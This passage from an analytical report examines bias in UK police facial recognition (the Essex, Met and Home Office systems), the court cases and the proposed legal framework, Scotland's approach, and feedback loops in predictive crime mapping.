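| 63 | 83.1% | 0% | 0% |

At a setting of 50, the differences in false alerts by sex and ethnicity were statistically significant. At 55, the setting Essex uses, they weren't, but only because so few errors remained. All seven false alerts came from three people: a Black woman, a Black man and an Asian man. The laboratory calls the software "equitable" at that setting because it found no significant difference, but a difference could still exist.

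Larger watchlists also produce more false alerts. At a threshold of 50 and with 18,000 faces on the list, the software would wrongly flag a Black woman about once in 375 passes. National guidance suggests a limit of one in 1,000. With 1,800 faces, close to the average in Essex, the rate would be about one in 3,700. A threshold that keeps false alerts within the suggested limit in Essex could therefore exceed it with a London watchlist.

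### The Essex study and the pause

Essex Police also commissioned criminologists at the University of Cambridge to test the software. In February 2025, 188 actors walked past the force's vans in Chelmsford during live deployments. At the usual threshold of 55, the system recognised 50.7% of those on the watchlist, according to Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex police pause*.

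The system recognised men more often than women, and Black people significantly more often than others. According to the force, if 100 Black and 100 white people from the watchlist walked past, it would identify about ten more Black people than white people. Unlike the bias in the Met's false alerts, this bias affects people the police are looking for, because a wanted white man is more likely to get past the van undetected than a wanted Black man.

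In the laboratory's tests, the system also found a higher share of Black men (94%) than white men (86%), but this difference could have been chance. Part of it also arose because more of the Black volunteers had attended on the day with the best results. The laboratory's overall rate of 89% was far higher than the Cambridge figure, probably because the laboratory used different cameras and places. The Cambridge figure is the better guide to how well the vans work in Essex, because the researchers tested them there.

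False alerts were rare in the Cambridge study, but four of the six people misidentified were Black, although Black people made up only a quarter of the actors. The researchers thought this "unlikely to be due to chance alone", according to Wilding and Booth's *Essex police pauses facial recognition camera use after study finds racial bias*. Chance alone would produce four or more Black people out of six about once in 27 times, so the result is suggestive but not conclusive. Still, it doesn't fit Essex Police's own summary, *Live Facial Recognition* (2026), which claims that neither study found evidence of disproportionate false identification.

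Essex Police stopped its deployments on 26 August 2025, after three false alerts in nine days. It also paused them because of the Cambridge results, but it isn't clear whether the force had resumed them after the August stop. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the data protection regulator, made the pause public in March 2026, a few days after the study came out. By 20 March the force was planning to resume deployments, according to Big Brother Watch's *Essex Police to resume deploying facial recognition following bias risks* (2026).

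Before resuming, Essex revised its procedures and Corsight updated the software. Corsight says the update reduced the disparity, but neither study seems to have tested the new version. The force kept the threshold at 55 on the advice of Paul Taylor, the Police Chief Scientific Adviser. He thought 51 was possible but might not be worth the extra false alarms, and he opposed going above 55 because the vans would miss a greater number of dangerous offenders.

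The vans have since performed much better. Biometric Update's *Essex police resume Corsight AI LFR with 57 arrests, no false matches* reports 173 alerts from 353,000 faces in 22 deployments. That is about one alert per 2,000 faces, compared with one per 7,300 before. The software update can't explain the whole increase. If the vans had been recognising about half of the wanted people who passed them, even perfect software would only have doubled the alert rate. Essex must also have changed its watchlists or sent the vans to places where more of the people on them go.

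Jake Hurfurt of Big Brother Watch called the episode a "fiasco" and accused Essex Police of accepting the supplier's claims and deploying a system it hadn't tested. That is partly unfair, because the force had tested the software on its own officers in July 2024 and had looked at American test results, though neither could show how the van-mounted system would perform on different groups in a real Essex street. The force also deserves credit for commissioning the study, whose findings embarrassed it.

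### The retrospective system

In December 2025 the Home Office published the test results that started much of the public argument about biased facial recognition. The tests covered an algorithm from the German company Cognitec that searches the Police National Database, not the vans or the Essex software. Forces and other agencies run about 25,000 of these searches a month against about 19 million custody photographs, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025).

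The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) describes the test, which used photographs of the same 401 volunteers and a database of about 180,000 custody images. The laboratory ran 3,513 searches for people who were in the database and 3,914 for people who weren't. With no threshold applied, the right photograph came first in all but three of the 3,513 searches for people in the database.

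The problem was in searches for people who weren't in the database, for which a good system should return nobody. The middle column below gives the share of these searches that returned at least one wrong person at a threshold of 0.8. The last column gives the share of people in the database whom the software found at the stricter threshold of 0.9, where it returned no wrong candidates.

| Group | Wrong candidate returned (0.8) | Right person found (0.9) |
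|---|---|---|
| Asian women | 3.0% | 96.9% |
| Asian men | 5.3% | 99.0% |
| Black women | 9.9% | 90.1% |
| Black men | 0.4% | 83.0% |
| White women | 0.1% | 92.1% |
| White men | 0.0% | 90.5% |

Overall, the rate of wrong candidates was 5.5% for Black people, 4.0% for Asian people and 0.04% for white people. The figure for white people probably rests on a single search, so the exact ratio between the Black and white rates, nearly 140 to 1, means little, but the gap is far too large to be chance. A stricter threshold doesn't make the software fair, because at 0.9 it misses Black people more often than white or Asian people.

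The Home Office doesn't say what threshold police use, but says it finds the right person in over 99% of searches. In the laboratory's results, that rate corresponds to a threshold of about 0.8 or lower, where the gap in wrong candidates is large. Police knew of the bias. Wilding and Boffey's *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* reports that forces successfully lobbied to keep using the biased system after complaining that a more accurate version produced fewer potential suspects.

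An error in a retrospective search harms somebody whose custody photograph resembles the CCTV picture, and who may become a suspect because of it. The laboratory estimated the demographic mix of these wrong candidates, assuming police search for the same mix of people as they arrest. Black women account for about 1% of the arrests it used, but would be 9% of the wrong top candidates at a threshold of 0.7. White men account for 69% of the arrests and would be 29%.

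Real searches may well produce errors more often than the test did. The national database is about 100 times larger than the one used in the test, so each face has more potential lookalikes, and a still from a shop camera is usually of much lower quality than the laboratory's photographs.

The ICO complained in its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) that nobody had told it about the bias, despite its regular contact with the Home Office and police. The APCC said there was no evidence of harm in any individual case, but this was "more by luck than design", according to the technology news site DIGIT.

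### Misidentifications and the human check

Police leaders and the Home Office rely on people to catch the software's mistakes. In a retrospective search, a trained operator compares the faces, an investigating officer reviews the match, and police are supposed to look for other evidence before acting. With live cameras, an officer in the street has only moments to compare two faces.

Shaun Thompson, a volunteer who works against knife crime, was walking near London Bridge in February 2024 when a Met camera wrongly matched him with a man on the watchlist. The officers who received the alert didn't spot the mistake and stopped him. He says they asked for his fingerprints and threatened to arrest him, even though he showed them identification, before letting him go. Big Brother Watch cited his case in its February 2026 submission to the Home Office, and he has challenged the Met in court.

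Essex Police has published unusually detailed accounts of its errors. In the Southend case, staff had uploaded a thumbnail instead of the original photograph. The software wrongly matched it with a member of the public, whom officers then approached. Corsight changed the system to reject poor images, but on 18 August 2025 the system accepted another tiny image and produced another false alert.

The two errors that followed had different causes. On 23 August the match scored 55.19, only just above the threshold, and the person stopped looked a lot like the photograph. On 26 August the system confused somebody with a missing child whose photograph showed the face from the side. That match scored 75.46, so a threshold high enough to prevent it would also have missed many people the police were right to look for. Essex instead raised the minimum face size that the system accepts.

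In both cases, the officers saw two similar faces and accepted the software's match. Officers can catch obvious errors, such as a teenager matched with a pensioner, but most of the software's mistakes involve people who look alike, and these can fool an officer too. Talking to the person and checking their identity is more effective. None of the Met's ten false alerts in 2024-25 led to an arrest, but after a false alert, officers can make this check only once they have stopped an innocent person.

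Retrospective searches allow more time for checks, but these checks can also fail. In February 2026, Liberty Investigates and the Guardian revealed that police had arrested a man for a burglary in a city 100 miles away that he had never visited. According to Wilding and Booth, the software had confused him with another man of South Asian heritage. If officers followed the procedure, at least two people had looked at the match before the arrest.

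Nobody seems to have measured how often human reviewers catch these errors, or whether they catch them equally well for all ethnic groups. The laboratory explicitly left this out of its tests. Researchers could easily study it by giving operators a mixture of correct and false matches from closed cases, without revealing which were which, and counting how many of each they accepted.

### The replacement promised for 2027

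On 4 November 2026 the Home Office announced that forces could roll out a new retrospective facial recognition algorithm from 2027, and described the algorithm as "proven to be highly accurate and without bias". It also promised to make clear that police technologies must be rigorously and independently tested for age, gender and racial bias.

The algorithm, from the French company Idemia, put the right person first in all 3,513 searches in the National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm for Home Office* (2025). Two photographs of the same person never scored below 3,981, and photographs of two different people never scored above 3,051 (the laboratory excluded a pair of identical twins). Any threshold between those scores therefore gave no errors for any group.

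"Without bias" accurately describes the results of that test at those settings, but not the software in all conditions. At a much stricter threshold of 7,727, Idemia's algorithm found 95.3% of Black men but only 90.2% of Black women. Police are unlikely to choose such a high setting, but poor photographs could have a similar effect. The faces in the test were large and mostly sharp, with about 200 pixels between the eyes. Blurred CCTV stills would produce lower scores for correct matches, while 19 million custody photographs would include closer lookalikes than the 180,000 in the test did. The gap between the scores of correct matches and lookalikes, which made the perfect result possible, could therefore shrink or disappear. In its 2025 summary, the Home Office had made the more limited and accurate claim that police could use the algorithm "at settings with no significant demographic variation".

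The replacement is still very likely to be a large improvement, and the delay is harder to defend than the choice of algorithm. The Home Office had the results by October 2025 and planned operational tests for early 2026. If forces kept searching at the usual rate, they have run about 300,000 searches since the results came out, presumably most with the old software. Upgrading the old software might have helped sooner. Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software* says police were using version 5.5 when 5.9 was available, and Cognitec claims its upgrades have greatly reduced bias.

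Critics want more than a test before purchase. In March, the ICO said all forces should routinely test for discriminatory outcomes, including those caused by the make-up of watchlists, according to Sky News' *Essex Police pauses use of live facial recognition cameras* (2026). Laboratory tests of an algorithm cannot detect outcomes caused by watchlists. Big Brother Watch wants Parliament to ban live facial recognition, however accurate it becomes.

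The most useful next test of the new retrospective system would use real CCTV stills from solved cases and the full national database. The Home Office could then publish the results at the threshold police use, broken down by ethnicity and sex.

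## The law on police facial recognition

Parliament has never passed a law specifically on police facial recognition. Forces in England and Wales use it under general police powers, limited by privacy and equality law and by policies that the police largely write themselves. In 2020 the Court of Appeal found that South Wales Police had used live facial recognition (LFR) unlawfully, and in April 2026 the High Court upheld the Metropolitan Police's policy. The government promised a dedicated law in November 2026, but hasn't yet put a Bill before Parliament.

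### The present law

For DNA and fingerprints, Acts of Parliament set out when police may take them and how long they may keep them. Facial recognition has no equivalent. Police rely on the common law, the rules that judges have built up case by case, which gives them a general power to prevent and detect crime. Four other sets of rules limit how they use that power:

- The Human Rights Act 1998 lets people enforce the European Convention on Human Rights in British courts. Article 8 of the Convention protects private life, Article 10 freedom of expression and Article 11 freedom of assembly.
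- Under the Data Protection Act 2018, police may process biometric data only where strictly necessary, and must assess the risks of high-risk uses in writing.
- The Equality Act 2010 includes the public sector equality duty, which obliges a force to consider beforehand whether a policy might discriminate.
- The Home Secretary's Surveillance Camera Code of Practice, the College of Policing's national guidance and each force's own policy cover the practical details, such as who can authorise a deployment.

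The Home Office's *Consultation on a new legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2025) calls the current legal framework a "patchwork". It gives the example of a Croydon resident who wants to know why police may scan faces on the local high street. The resident would typically have to read four pieces of legislation, a national guidance document, and the force's own policy, legal documents and impact assessments.

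Under the Convention, an interference with private life must pass two tests. It must be "in accordance with the law", meaning that published rules must make it reasonably foreseeable and prevent officers from acting arbitrarily. It must also be proportionate, so that the benefit justifies the intrusion. A force with vague rules can fail the first test even if all its deployments were sensible, and clear rules do not by themselves make a deployment proportionate.

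### Bridges v South Wales Police

Ed Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner from Cardiff, was near South Wales Police's facial recognition cameras in a shopping street in December 2017 and at a defence exhibition in March 2018. He wasn't on a watchlist, and the software would have deleted his image almost at once. With Liberty's support, he argued that scanning him had been unlawful. The Divisional Court, part of the High Court, rejected his whole case in 2019.

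He appealed on five grounds and won on three, according to the Court of Appeal's *Press Summary* (2020). The most important ground concerned the first Convention test. The judges held that officers had too much discretion because neither the legislation nor the force's policies gave clear guidance on where police could use LFR or whom they could put on a watchlist.

The data protection assessment was also deficient because the force had written it on the basis that LFR didn't infringe Article 8. The force had breached the equality duty too, by not taking reasonable steps to find out whether the software was biased by race or sex. The judges noted that there was no clear evidence of such bias, but the force still had a duty to check. A supplier's assurance or a lack of complaints would therefore be a weak defence for a force today, which is one reason independent accuracy tests matter legally.

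Bridges lost on proportionality. The court weighed the potentially great benefits of LFR against what it considered a minor effect on him. It also declined to rule on a further data protection point because both deployments came before the 2018 Act took effect. The court's order, *R (Bridges) v CC South Wales* (2020), declared the force's use of LFR unlawful on both dates "and on an ongoing basis". South Wales Police did not appeal.

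The ruling left forces free to resume using facial recognition once they had written better rules. The case also involved a smaller operation than today's. South Wales Police's watchlists held 400 to 800 people, and its system could hold at most 2,000. The Met now uses watchlists of about 18,000 faces, more than 20 times as many as the largest South Wales list.

### Thompson and Carlo v the Metropolitan Police

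Shaun Thompson, the volunteer whom officers stopped near London Bridge after a false match in February 2024, sued the Met with Silkie Carlo, the director of Big Brother Watch. According to the full judgment, *R (Thompson and Carlo) v Commissioner of Police for the Metropolis* (Holgate and Farbey, 2026), the man on the watchlist was Thompson's brother, who was on bail on suspicion of seriously injuring Thompson. The officers doubted that they had the right man but questioned Thompson anyway.

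The pair started their claim in May 2024. The Met had decided in March to review its policy, and asked for the case to be put on hold. It accepted that parts of the policy were unclear and could make its approach look more permissive than intended. It published a new policy that September and later paid Thompson a settlement over the old one. The claimants then challenged the new policy, so the court never ruled on the one under which officers had stopped Thompson.

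They accepted that police have the power to use LFR, and said only that the policy left officers too free to decide where to use it, contrary to Articles 8, 10 and 11. They used an analysis by Martin Utley, a professor of operational research, to argue that the Met could in practice choose almost any busy part of London. The Equality and Human Rights Commission, the official equality watchdog, intervened with written submissions and evidence from the head of its work on police LFR.

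The court heard the case on 27 and 28 January 2026, immediately after the white paper came out, and dismissed it on 21 April. According to the High Court's *Press Summary* (2026), the policy allows LFR only for listed purposes, such as policing crime hotspots. It also sets criteria for watchlists and requires a chain of senior approval and a proportionality assessment, which must cover the risk of deterring people from lawful protest. The judges found that these rules together constrained officers enough and filled the gaps identified in Bridges.

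Much of the dispute concerned hotspots. The Met may identify them partly from "operational experience", which the claimants thought too subjective. The judges took the phrase to mean the force's collective, evidence-based experience, used alongside crime data, and not an individual officer's hunch. They also said the number of passers-by isn't a criterion, since some quiet places qualify as hotspots and many busy ones don't. They refused to admit Utley's reports because the geographical reach of LFR didn't help them decide whether the policy was lawful.

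That is a defensible reading of the legal test, but it leaves the practical complaint largely unanswered, because a clear rule can still cover much of a city. Nearly all the Met's deployments in 2026 were in the crime hotspots category, which the claimants considered too loose.

The ruling is more limited than Sir Mark Rowley, the Met's commissioner, suggested when he said the court had been clear that the force's use of LFR was lawful (Biometric Update, *London police win legal challenge against live facial recognition deployment*). The claimants did not argue that LFR was disproportionate or that the Met had breached its equality duty, and the judges described the argument about racial discrimination as "no more than faintly asserted". Page (2026), in *The legality of police live facial recognition policy*, also thinks the narrow challenge left significant questions unanswered. The court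 did not examine any other force's policy. A challenge to Essex or Greater Manchester police would have to start with that force's own documents, although lawyers would certainly cite this judgment.

Carlo told LBC that the legal battle was "far from over", and Thompson said he would seek to challenge the ruling. Big Brother Watch has been campaigning in support of an appeal. No appeal judgment seems to have appeared by 5 December.

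### The consultation

The Home Office consulted on a new law from 4 December 2025 to 12 February 2026. In its view, police already had a legal basis for facial recognition, but the existing rules were too complicated to give them the confidence to use it "at significantly greater scale", or to reassure the public consistently. The consultation's 17 questions also covered technology that infers emotions or intentions from people's movements, and software that recognises objects such as bags and jackets.

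The replies differed most over which crimes justify the technology. In the Home Office's survey of 3,920 adults, 88% thought LFR acceptable for terrorism and 76% for burglary, theft and robbery, but only 56% for antisocial behaviour. William Webster, the government's Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, wanted intrusive technology kept for "very serious offences" in *Commissioner's response to the live facial recognition consultation* (2026). That is a much tighter limit than the police have now. He also proposed making it an offence to use the technology unless the law specifically allowed it.

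The *Information Commissioner's response to Home Office Consultation on a new legal framework* (2026) agreed that the seriousness of the harm should count. It also said police shouldn't add up many minor harms to justify an intrusive use that seriously harms a few people. That could matter for shop theft, where each offence may be small but the total is large.

At present a police superintendent normally authorises an LFR deployment. Webster wanted an independent regulator to approve high-risk uses in advance. Liberty, in *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026), also asked for independent authorisation, with the permitted purposes listed in statute, modelled on the European Union's AI Act. Gikay (2026), in *Response to the UK Government's consultation on new legal framework*, preferred authorisation that becomes stricter as the risk rises, with the main safeguards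 in an Act and the details in secondary legislation, which ministers can update more easily. PROBabLE Futures also wanted advance permission only for high-risk uses.

Independent approval would be slow if a regulator had to consider every deployment, but it could instead approve a type of deployment, such as LFR in town centres with watchlists of a certain kind, and let superintendents choose the dates. Police leaders would probably still object. After the High Court judgment, Rowley urged ministers and Parliament to "enable, rather than over-regulate" such technology, as *Scotland Yard can keep using live facial recognition on people in London* reports.

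Campaigners disagreed with the Home Office about whether some uses should be allowed at all. Privacy International wanted the law to prohibit several uses, including live and handheld facial recognition and any use at protests. Big Brother Watch's *Response to Home Office Consultation on Police Use of FRT* (2026) called the consultation "especially urgent" because the technology had spread through police forces and private companies without specific legislation.

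The Home Office had proposed rules that would cover only law enforcement. JUSTICE (2026) wanted the rules to depend on a tool's purpose, whatever its technology, and to cover every public body that enforces the law, such as councils and the tax authority. Page argued in *Two cameras, two rules* for consistent standards for police and private users of LFR in public spaces. Webster also wanted businesses covered, since police often use footage from cameras they don't own. The ICO thought extending the rules to other organisations needed further consultation.

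The ICO's main disagreement with the Home Office was over supervision. The Home Office proposed a "one stop shop" that would probably take over the work of Webster's office and the Forensic Science Regulator. The ICO didn't object to that merger, but it opposed giving all oversight to a single body, because the ICO enforces data protection law, which applies to every face the police scan. The new body and the ICO might then give a force contradictory instructions, so the ICO proposed putting detailed rules in the Act for both to apply.

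### Searches of passport photographs

The consultation also asked when police should be able to run facial recognition searches on other government databases, such as those holding passport and immigration photographs. Custody databases mostly contain people police have arrested, whereas the passport database contains people who applied for a passport. The Passport Office keeps their photographs for 80 years.

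Police can already ask Home Office staff to search these photographs. The staff must be satisfied that the search is proportionate, likely to work and in the public interest, that police have exhausted less intrusive options, and that sharing the result would be lawful. They allow searches only for serious crime, national security and the protection of life. The Home Office suggested that police systems could run the searches directly under specific conditions, and asked whether to allow this for serious offences, for missing people and to identify injured or dead people.

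In an ICO survey, 68% were at least somewhat comfortable with police searching passport photographs. The ICO still wanted further analysis and a debate in Parliament, because the consultation didn't explain the "specific conditions" well enough to assess them. Detectives with direct access would also search more often, even under the same written criteria, because they wouldn't have to persuade someone in another department first.

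### Money before the law

The government announced the 40 new vans on 26 January, 17 days before the consultation closed. Liberty objected at the time. Carlo had said in December that a government taking the consultation seriously would halt police use of facial recognition until it ended, instead of funding more of it (Biometric Update).

The government argues that existing law already allows police to use facial recognition, as Jones, the policing minister, wrote in her foreword to the Home Office consultation. The High Court's ruling in April supported her, at least for the Met. The Home Office did not ask in any of the consultation's 17 questions whether police should use live facial recognition or buy more vans, so the announcement did not pre-empt the answer to any of them.

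But Jones also wrote that using the technology confidently, safely and consistently at a much greater scale "requires a more specific legal framework". Forty more vans would bring use to that scale, so by the Home Office's own reasoning, the law should have come first, or at least at the same time. Respondents who opposed LFR altogether could also reasonably conclude that the main decision had already been made.

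A complete halt would have meant giving up the arrests made with LFR, which numbered more than 100 a month at the Met alone. The government could instead have ordered the vans and let experienced forces continue, while asking forces new to LFR to wait for the new rules. Webster said in November that he had seen differences in practice between forces. More vans under the present rules could increase those differences.

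### The government's response

The Home Office had promised to reply within 12 weeks of the consultation closing, but published its reply on 4 November, about six months late. The Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026) says the government intends to create a statutory framework with specific powers and obligations for those authorised to use these technologies. The framework would cover "other public bodies" as well as law enforcement, which is closer to what Webster and JUSTICE wanted than the original proposal was.

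Specific powers would give the police a firmer legal basis than the common law does. They could also restrict the police, because a force with a power to use LFR for listed purposes would find it harder to justify using it for others. How much they restricted the police would depend on Parliament's wording, since a power to use facial recognition "for the prevention of crime" would rule out very little.

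In its news release the Home Office also promised a law making clear that facial recognition must be "intelligence led and proportionate". It promised independent testing of police technologies for bias by age, gender and race, which it already requires for facial recognition algorithms that it funds. Extending the requirement to tools that forces buy themselves would close an obvious gap, but the tests would have to reflect real watchlists and settings, since the same software can pass at one threshold and fail at another.

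The new oversight body would advise on standards, scrutinise forces and make recommendations to ministers about emerging technologies. In "extreme cases" it could take enforcement action that leads to an injunction, a court order forbidding a force to use the technology. An injunction is a serious sanction, but the body would first have to convince a judge to grant it. The ICO can already issue an enforcement notice ordering an organisation to stop processing personal data, without going to court. The new body would need a similar power for ordinary failings, such as a badly kept watchlist. The consultation had suggested compliance notices, which would set out what a force had to put right.

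The government would write a statutory code of practice for police in consultation with the new body, and a separate code for businesses, including shops that use facial recognition against thieves. The table compares these plans with what the two existing watchdogs had asked for in February.

| Issue | Webster | ICO | Government in November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervision | One regulator for the police to deal with | ICO keeps its role in data protection | New body takes over and expands existing oversight roles |
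| Who writes the police code | The regulator | The Home Secretary, with Parliament's approval | The government, consulting the regulator |
| Businesses | Same regime as the police | More consultation first | Separate statutory code |
| Limit on use | Very serious offences only | Seriousness should count | "Intelligence led and proportionate" |

Alex Murray of PoliceAI welcomed the plan, saying a clearer framework would help forces adopt the technology consistently and with public confidence. Dal Babu, a former Metropolitan Police chief superintendent, strongly supported the commitments. Computer Weekly's *Civil society* (2026) reports that rights groups had set out their own minimum human rights protections in a joint letter to the Home Office in June.

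Webster also welcomed the response, on 17 November. In the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner's *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026), he praised the compliance powers, the inclusion of other public services and Parliament's ability to add new technologies later. But he found that the response lacked detail in several important areas, and asked:

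- which safeguards will be in the Act and which only in the code
- how the law will measure necessity and proportionality
- who will decide whether a particular use works and is acceptable
- what "meaningful oversight" will involve in practice
- how national technical and operational standards will develop
- how anyone will enforce the rules on businesses
- whether the new body will have enough resources.

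The first two questions matter most for the public. Ministers can usually revise a code more easily than an Act, and "proportionate" means little until somebody decides what police should weigh. The last question, about funding, also matters because Webster's office decides certain police applications to keep people's biometrics, which by law only the commissioner can consider. A considerable backlog built up while the post was vacant for a significant period. The same could happen at a larger regulator if only its head could make certain decisions.

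### A van in a shopping street

The deployment in Powis Street, Woolwich, on 24 September shows how much the proposed test leaves undecided. The Met searched for 18,462 faces among 15,938 passers-by and made six arrests. Under that test, it would have to show that the deployment was intelligence-led, so that LFR is, in the Home Office's words, "only used when officers believe wanted people could be present in an area".

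Read literally, the test is very easy to pass. At the Met's usual rate, a deployment of this size should produce about ten alerts. The watchlist is so long that officers can truthfully believe somebody on it could be present in almost any busy street. They could have truthfully said this even outside Richmond station, where the cameras led to no arrests. The test also becomes easier to pass as the watchlist grows, when a safeguard should become harder to pass.

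A stricter version would require the Met to have a reason to expect particular people in Woolwich, such as a local address, a recent sighting or an offence committed nearby. The Met would then have to replace its apparently London-wide list with a much shorter one. It would lose some arrests, mainly of people wanted elsewhere who happened to pass the camera. But in the Croydon pilot, more than 60% of the people arrested had committed their offences in Croydon, so the Met might have found most of them with a list of local suspects.

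As a middle option, Parliament could accept crime data as sufficient intelligence about a place, without requiring intelligence about individuals. This is roughly how the Met works now, and the High Court has accepted it. The new test would then put the Met's policy into law and extend it to other forces, some of which may have looser rules. That would be worthwhile, but it wouldn't reduce the use of live facial recognition in London.

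Proportionality is harder to judge, because a superintendent has to assess it before anyone knows the results. Six arrests for rape would justify much more intrusion than six for missing a court date over a minor theft. Jones hinted at a limit when she said she wouldn't expect police to use the technology to find her over an unpaid parking fine, according to TechRadar's *UK policing minister promises new facial recognition camera laws*. Her example doesn't settle whether its use would be proportionate for shop theft, drugs or breaches of court orders.

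As announced, the test would almost certainly allow the Woolwich deployment. To make the test a real limit, Parliament would have to specify which offences can put someone on a watchlist and how closely each person on it must be connected with the area.

### The Police Reform Bill

The government plans to put these rules in the Police Reform Bill, which will also deal with police reorganisation. On 17 November, Webster was still waiting for the government to lay the Bill before Parliament, and there was still no Bill in early December. Some coverage could give the impression that Parliament already has a text. EconoTimes' *UK Commissioner Backs Facial Recognition Rules, Seeks Oversight Details* (2026), for example, describes what the Bill "would cover".

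The police reorganisation is controversial and has already been delayed. If the same Bill covers facial recognition, a dispute over force mergers or the Home Secretary's powers could also delay the facial recognition safeguards, which have wider support. A separate, shorter Bill would avoid this risk.

The rules would still be incomplete after the Bill passed. The government wants to consult the new regulator on the police code, so it will probably have to set up the regulator first. Even if Parliament passed the Bill quickly in 2027, the code might not apply until 2028. Until then, forces with new vans would use them under current law and their own policies.

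### Scotland

Police Scotland has not yet deployed live facial recognition (LFR). In June the Scottish government confirmed that it intended to make sure police use of facial recognition was lawful before deployments began, according to Computer Weekly's *Scottish minister clarifies police facial-recognition approach* (2026). The article contrasts this with a rollout in a "legal vacuum" in England and Wales. Two courts have applied detailed law to the subject, so "legal vacuum" goes too far, but deployment did come first in South Wales, where police started using LFR in 2017, lost in court three years later and then had to adopt better rules.

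Scotland, however, has not chosen to legislate first. Scottish ministers call the use of LFR "an operational matter for Police Scotland", within human rights and data protection law and the Scottish Biometrics Commissioner's statutory code. Webster called the code "a poor substitute for primary legislation". He believes nothing prevents the force from buying and using the equipment, although it would presumably have to go through a human rights review run by its oversight body, the Scottish Police Authority. *Scotland in 'perilous position' over police use of facial recognition tech* (O'Sullivan, 2026) reports his warning that, without legislation, Police Scotland would decide for itself what counts as necessary and proportionate.

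Scotland's biometrics commissioner, Brian Plastow, agrees that Scotland needs a law and renewed his call for one in September (O'Sullivan, 2026, *Scotland's biometrics commissioner renews call for legislation*). He had also offered the Home Office a blueprint for England and Wales (Scottish Biometrics Commissioner, 2025, *Consultation on potential new blueprint and legal framework for England and Wales*).

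Because Scotland has waited, people there have avoided nine years of scans under disputed rules, and its parliament has time to learn from the English and Welsh cases. But Police Scotland said in September 2025 that it would continue working towards live facial recognition (LFR), with possible uses including nightlife areas and searches for missing people. If the UK Parliament passes its Bill and Scotland does not legislate, Police Scotland could start using LFR on much the same legal basis that UK ministers now consider inadequate for wider use.

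## Predictive policing, linked data and video search

The government also plans to map crime across England and Wales, link police records nationally and use AI to search video. Police can use such tools to decide which street to patrol, which car to stop or which person to watch. Trials show that patrolling small high-crime areas works, but there is much less evidence that software can pick out dangerous people. The planned law on biometrics would probably not cover predictions about either places or people.

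### What the white paper commits to

The Home Office makes these commitments in the white paper:

- A crime map for England and Wales, which would start with knife crime. A new Crime Prevention Unit would share the map with local areas and work to add other data, "for example from health and education".
- Technology that connects each force's own systems and links police data nationally, run by a new National Data Integration and Exploitation Service.
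- A requirement for all forces to share data into designated national datasets.

The white paper mentions video analysis only for CCTV footage. In its news release of the same day, the Home Office also promised tools to identify suspects from doorbell and mobile phone footage.

The white paper doesn't use the word "predictive". Its closest wording is in a passage on hiring specialists, which says officers should work with crime analysts to use "data that predicts hotspots". In the summary, the Home Office also promises technology that can link and analyse data in seconds, "spotting patterns of offending and dangerous behaviour". It doesn't define dangerous behaviour, which could mean repeated stabbings in one street or one man's history of attacking his partners. Identifying these would require very different software.

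Ministers had been more direct in August 2025, when they announced £4 million for prototypes of an AI map to predict where crime was likely to happen. They wanted it working by 2030 and said it would help police catch criminals before they struck. The white paper's map is probably the same project. Sir Andy Marsh, the head of the College of Policing, has also supported using predictive tools to target the men who pose the greatest danger to women.

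### Maps, scores and searches

Crime-mapping software divides a town into small squares and ranks them by the crimes recorded in each, usually giving recent ones more weight. Suppose a burglary scores one point if it happened this month, half a point if it happened last month and a quarter of a point if it happened the month before. A square with two burglaries this month and two last month scores three points, so it gets the patrol ahead of a square with eight burglaries two months ago, which scores two. The method works reasonably well for burglary because burglars often return to the same few streets.

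A risk score ranks people. To build one, developers take old records of people whose later behaviour is known and look for details that were more common among those who reoffended. A very simple model might add two points for each arrest for violence and one for each missed court date. If 30% of the people who scored five points in the past were arrested for violence within two years, police might treat everyone with five points as high risk. But the other 70% were not arrested for violence, and the score can't distinguish them from the 30% who were.

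A search looks through stored records for a person, an object or a pattern. Suppose police want to know which cars passed near all four burglaries in a series. The town has 50,000 cars, and each has a one in ten chance of passing any one of the scenes at the relevant time. If those chances are independent, about five cars will pass all four scenes by coincidence. The true number would be higher, because commuters and delivery drivers repeat their routes. The search is still very useful because it cuts 50,000 cars to a list a detective can check, but being on the list doesn't show that a driver is a burglar.

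### How a crime map can feed on its own results

Police record some offences, such as drug possession, mostly when an officer is there to find them, so a map built on those records partly shows where officers have been.

In a hypothetical example, two neighbourhoods, A and B, have the same amount of drug crime. Ten patrols cover them, and each normally finds two offences a month. In the first month, five patrols go to each neighbourhood, but by chance officers record 12 offences in A and eight in B. From then on, the software adds up all recorded offences and sends eight patrols to the neighbourhood with the higher total.

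| Month | Patrols in A and B | Offences recorded in A and B | A's share of all recorded offences so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 and 5 | 12 and 8 | 60% |
| 2 | 8 and 2 | 16 and 4 | 70% |
| 3 | 8 and 2 | 16 and 4 | 73% |
| 12 | 8 and 2 | 16 and 4 | 78% |

After a year, A looks more than three times as bad as B, although they differ only by one month's luck. An officer who checked the forecast against the records would conclude that the software was accurate.

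The result depends heavily on the rule for allocating patrols. If the software had sent patrols in proportion to recorded crime, A would have kept about 60% of them, and the original error would have persisted without growing.

Reports from victims weaken the effect, because people report burglaries and stolen cars whether or not a patrol is nearby. If residents of A and B each report 40 burglaries a month and the map counts these along with the drug offences, A's share in a typical month falls from 80% to 56%. If the map counts only the burglaries, the patrols can't add to the score. A 2018 mathematical analysis by Danielle Ensign and colleagues also found that residents' reports reduce this feedback. It showed that developers still need to correct for the number of patrols if the model learns from crimes that officers discover.

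Victim reports have their own bias. According to the white paper, people report less than half of crime to the police. Suppose two areas each have 100 burglaries, but residents report 60 in the first and only 40 in the second, where they trust the police less. Police using a map based on those reports will send fewer patrols to the second area, where residents already feel badly served.

Hospital data could help with this, which is the best argument for adding health records to the map. Emergency departments in Cardiff began asking injured patients where they had been attacked, and passed the places and times to the police without names. Curtis Florence and colleagues reported in 2011 that hospital admissions for violence fell from seven to five a month per 100,000 people in Cardiff, but rose from five to eight in comparable cities. Using health data this way doesn't require identifying patients,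 but the Home Office hasn't said whether its map will use only area totals or also records about individuals. That choice matters more for privacy than whether the data comes from a hospital or a school.

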